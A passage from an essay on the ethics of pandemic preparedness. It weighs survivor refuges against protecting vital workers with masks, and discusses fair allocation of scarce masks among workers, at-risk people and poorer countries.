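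People who care only about the near future have less reason to choose the refuge, because it wouldn't save most of the births expected in that period. About 130 million people are born each year, so the next 8.75 billion would normally arrive in less than 70 years. But if 1,000 survivors came out of a refuge and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would take about 1,600 years to return to 8 billion. If protected workers had prevented the collapse instead, around 200 billion people could have been born in that time.

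Given this slow start, the refuge in the example would be the better choice only for someone who gave full weight to people born over roughly the next 3,000 years. A government that discounted future lives by 1% a year would give a person born 1,600 years from now about one eight-millionth of the weight of a person born today. Justifying the refuge therefore requires valuing people much further into the future than one would guess from the figure of 8.75 billion.

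People may also want humanity to continue for personal reasons, such as love for their children or a wish for their work to outlast them. The shelters for 5,000 people mentioned earlier would cost $50 million, or about 15 cents per American. Many people would probably pay that without agreeing with Parfit, but they would be much less likely to support shelters that replaced their families' masks.

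### The fairness of protecting some workers first

If masks are scarce, protecting vital workers first means that a healthy power plant operator gets one before a retired person who is far more likely to die of the disease. The usual defense is that the retired person also needs electricity and water, not that the operator's life is worth more.

A lottery would give everyone an equal chance of getting a mask. With 27 million masks for 340 million Americans, that chance would be 8%, and only about 2 million of the 27 million vital workers would be protected. If the water and power then failed, nearly everyone, including most of the lottery's winners, would be worse off than if the workers had been given the masks. In an attack too mild to threaten those services, giving the masks to the people in most danger could save more lives. Whether it is fair to put workers first therefore depends on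 how close society is to losing its basic services.

Another argument for protecting vital workers doesn't depend on how many other people benefit. These workers have to leave home so that everyone else can stay there. A government that asks them to take that risk owes them protection, even if vital services would survive without them. This duty applies as much to a delivery driver or a farm worker as to an engineer who would be hard to replace.

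A priority list can still be unfair in practice. Industries with good lobbyists may get their employees classed as vital, while undocumented farm workers may avoid registering for a mask. Publishing the criteria early would give people time to challenge them. Employers could also hand out masks at work without asking about immigration status.

A rich country could avoid most of this dilemma by buying masks for everyone early. Poorer countries may not have that choice. If they have to wait until the United States and China have supplied their own populations, an American office worker could get a mask before a nurse or a water engineer in Malawi. The nurse and the engineer would come first whether masks were allocated by usefulness or by risk.
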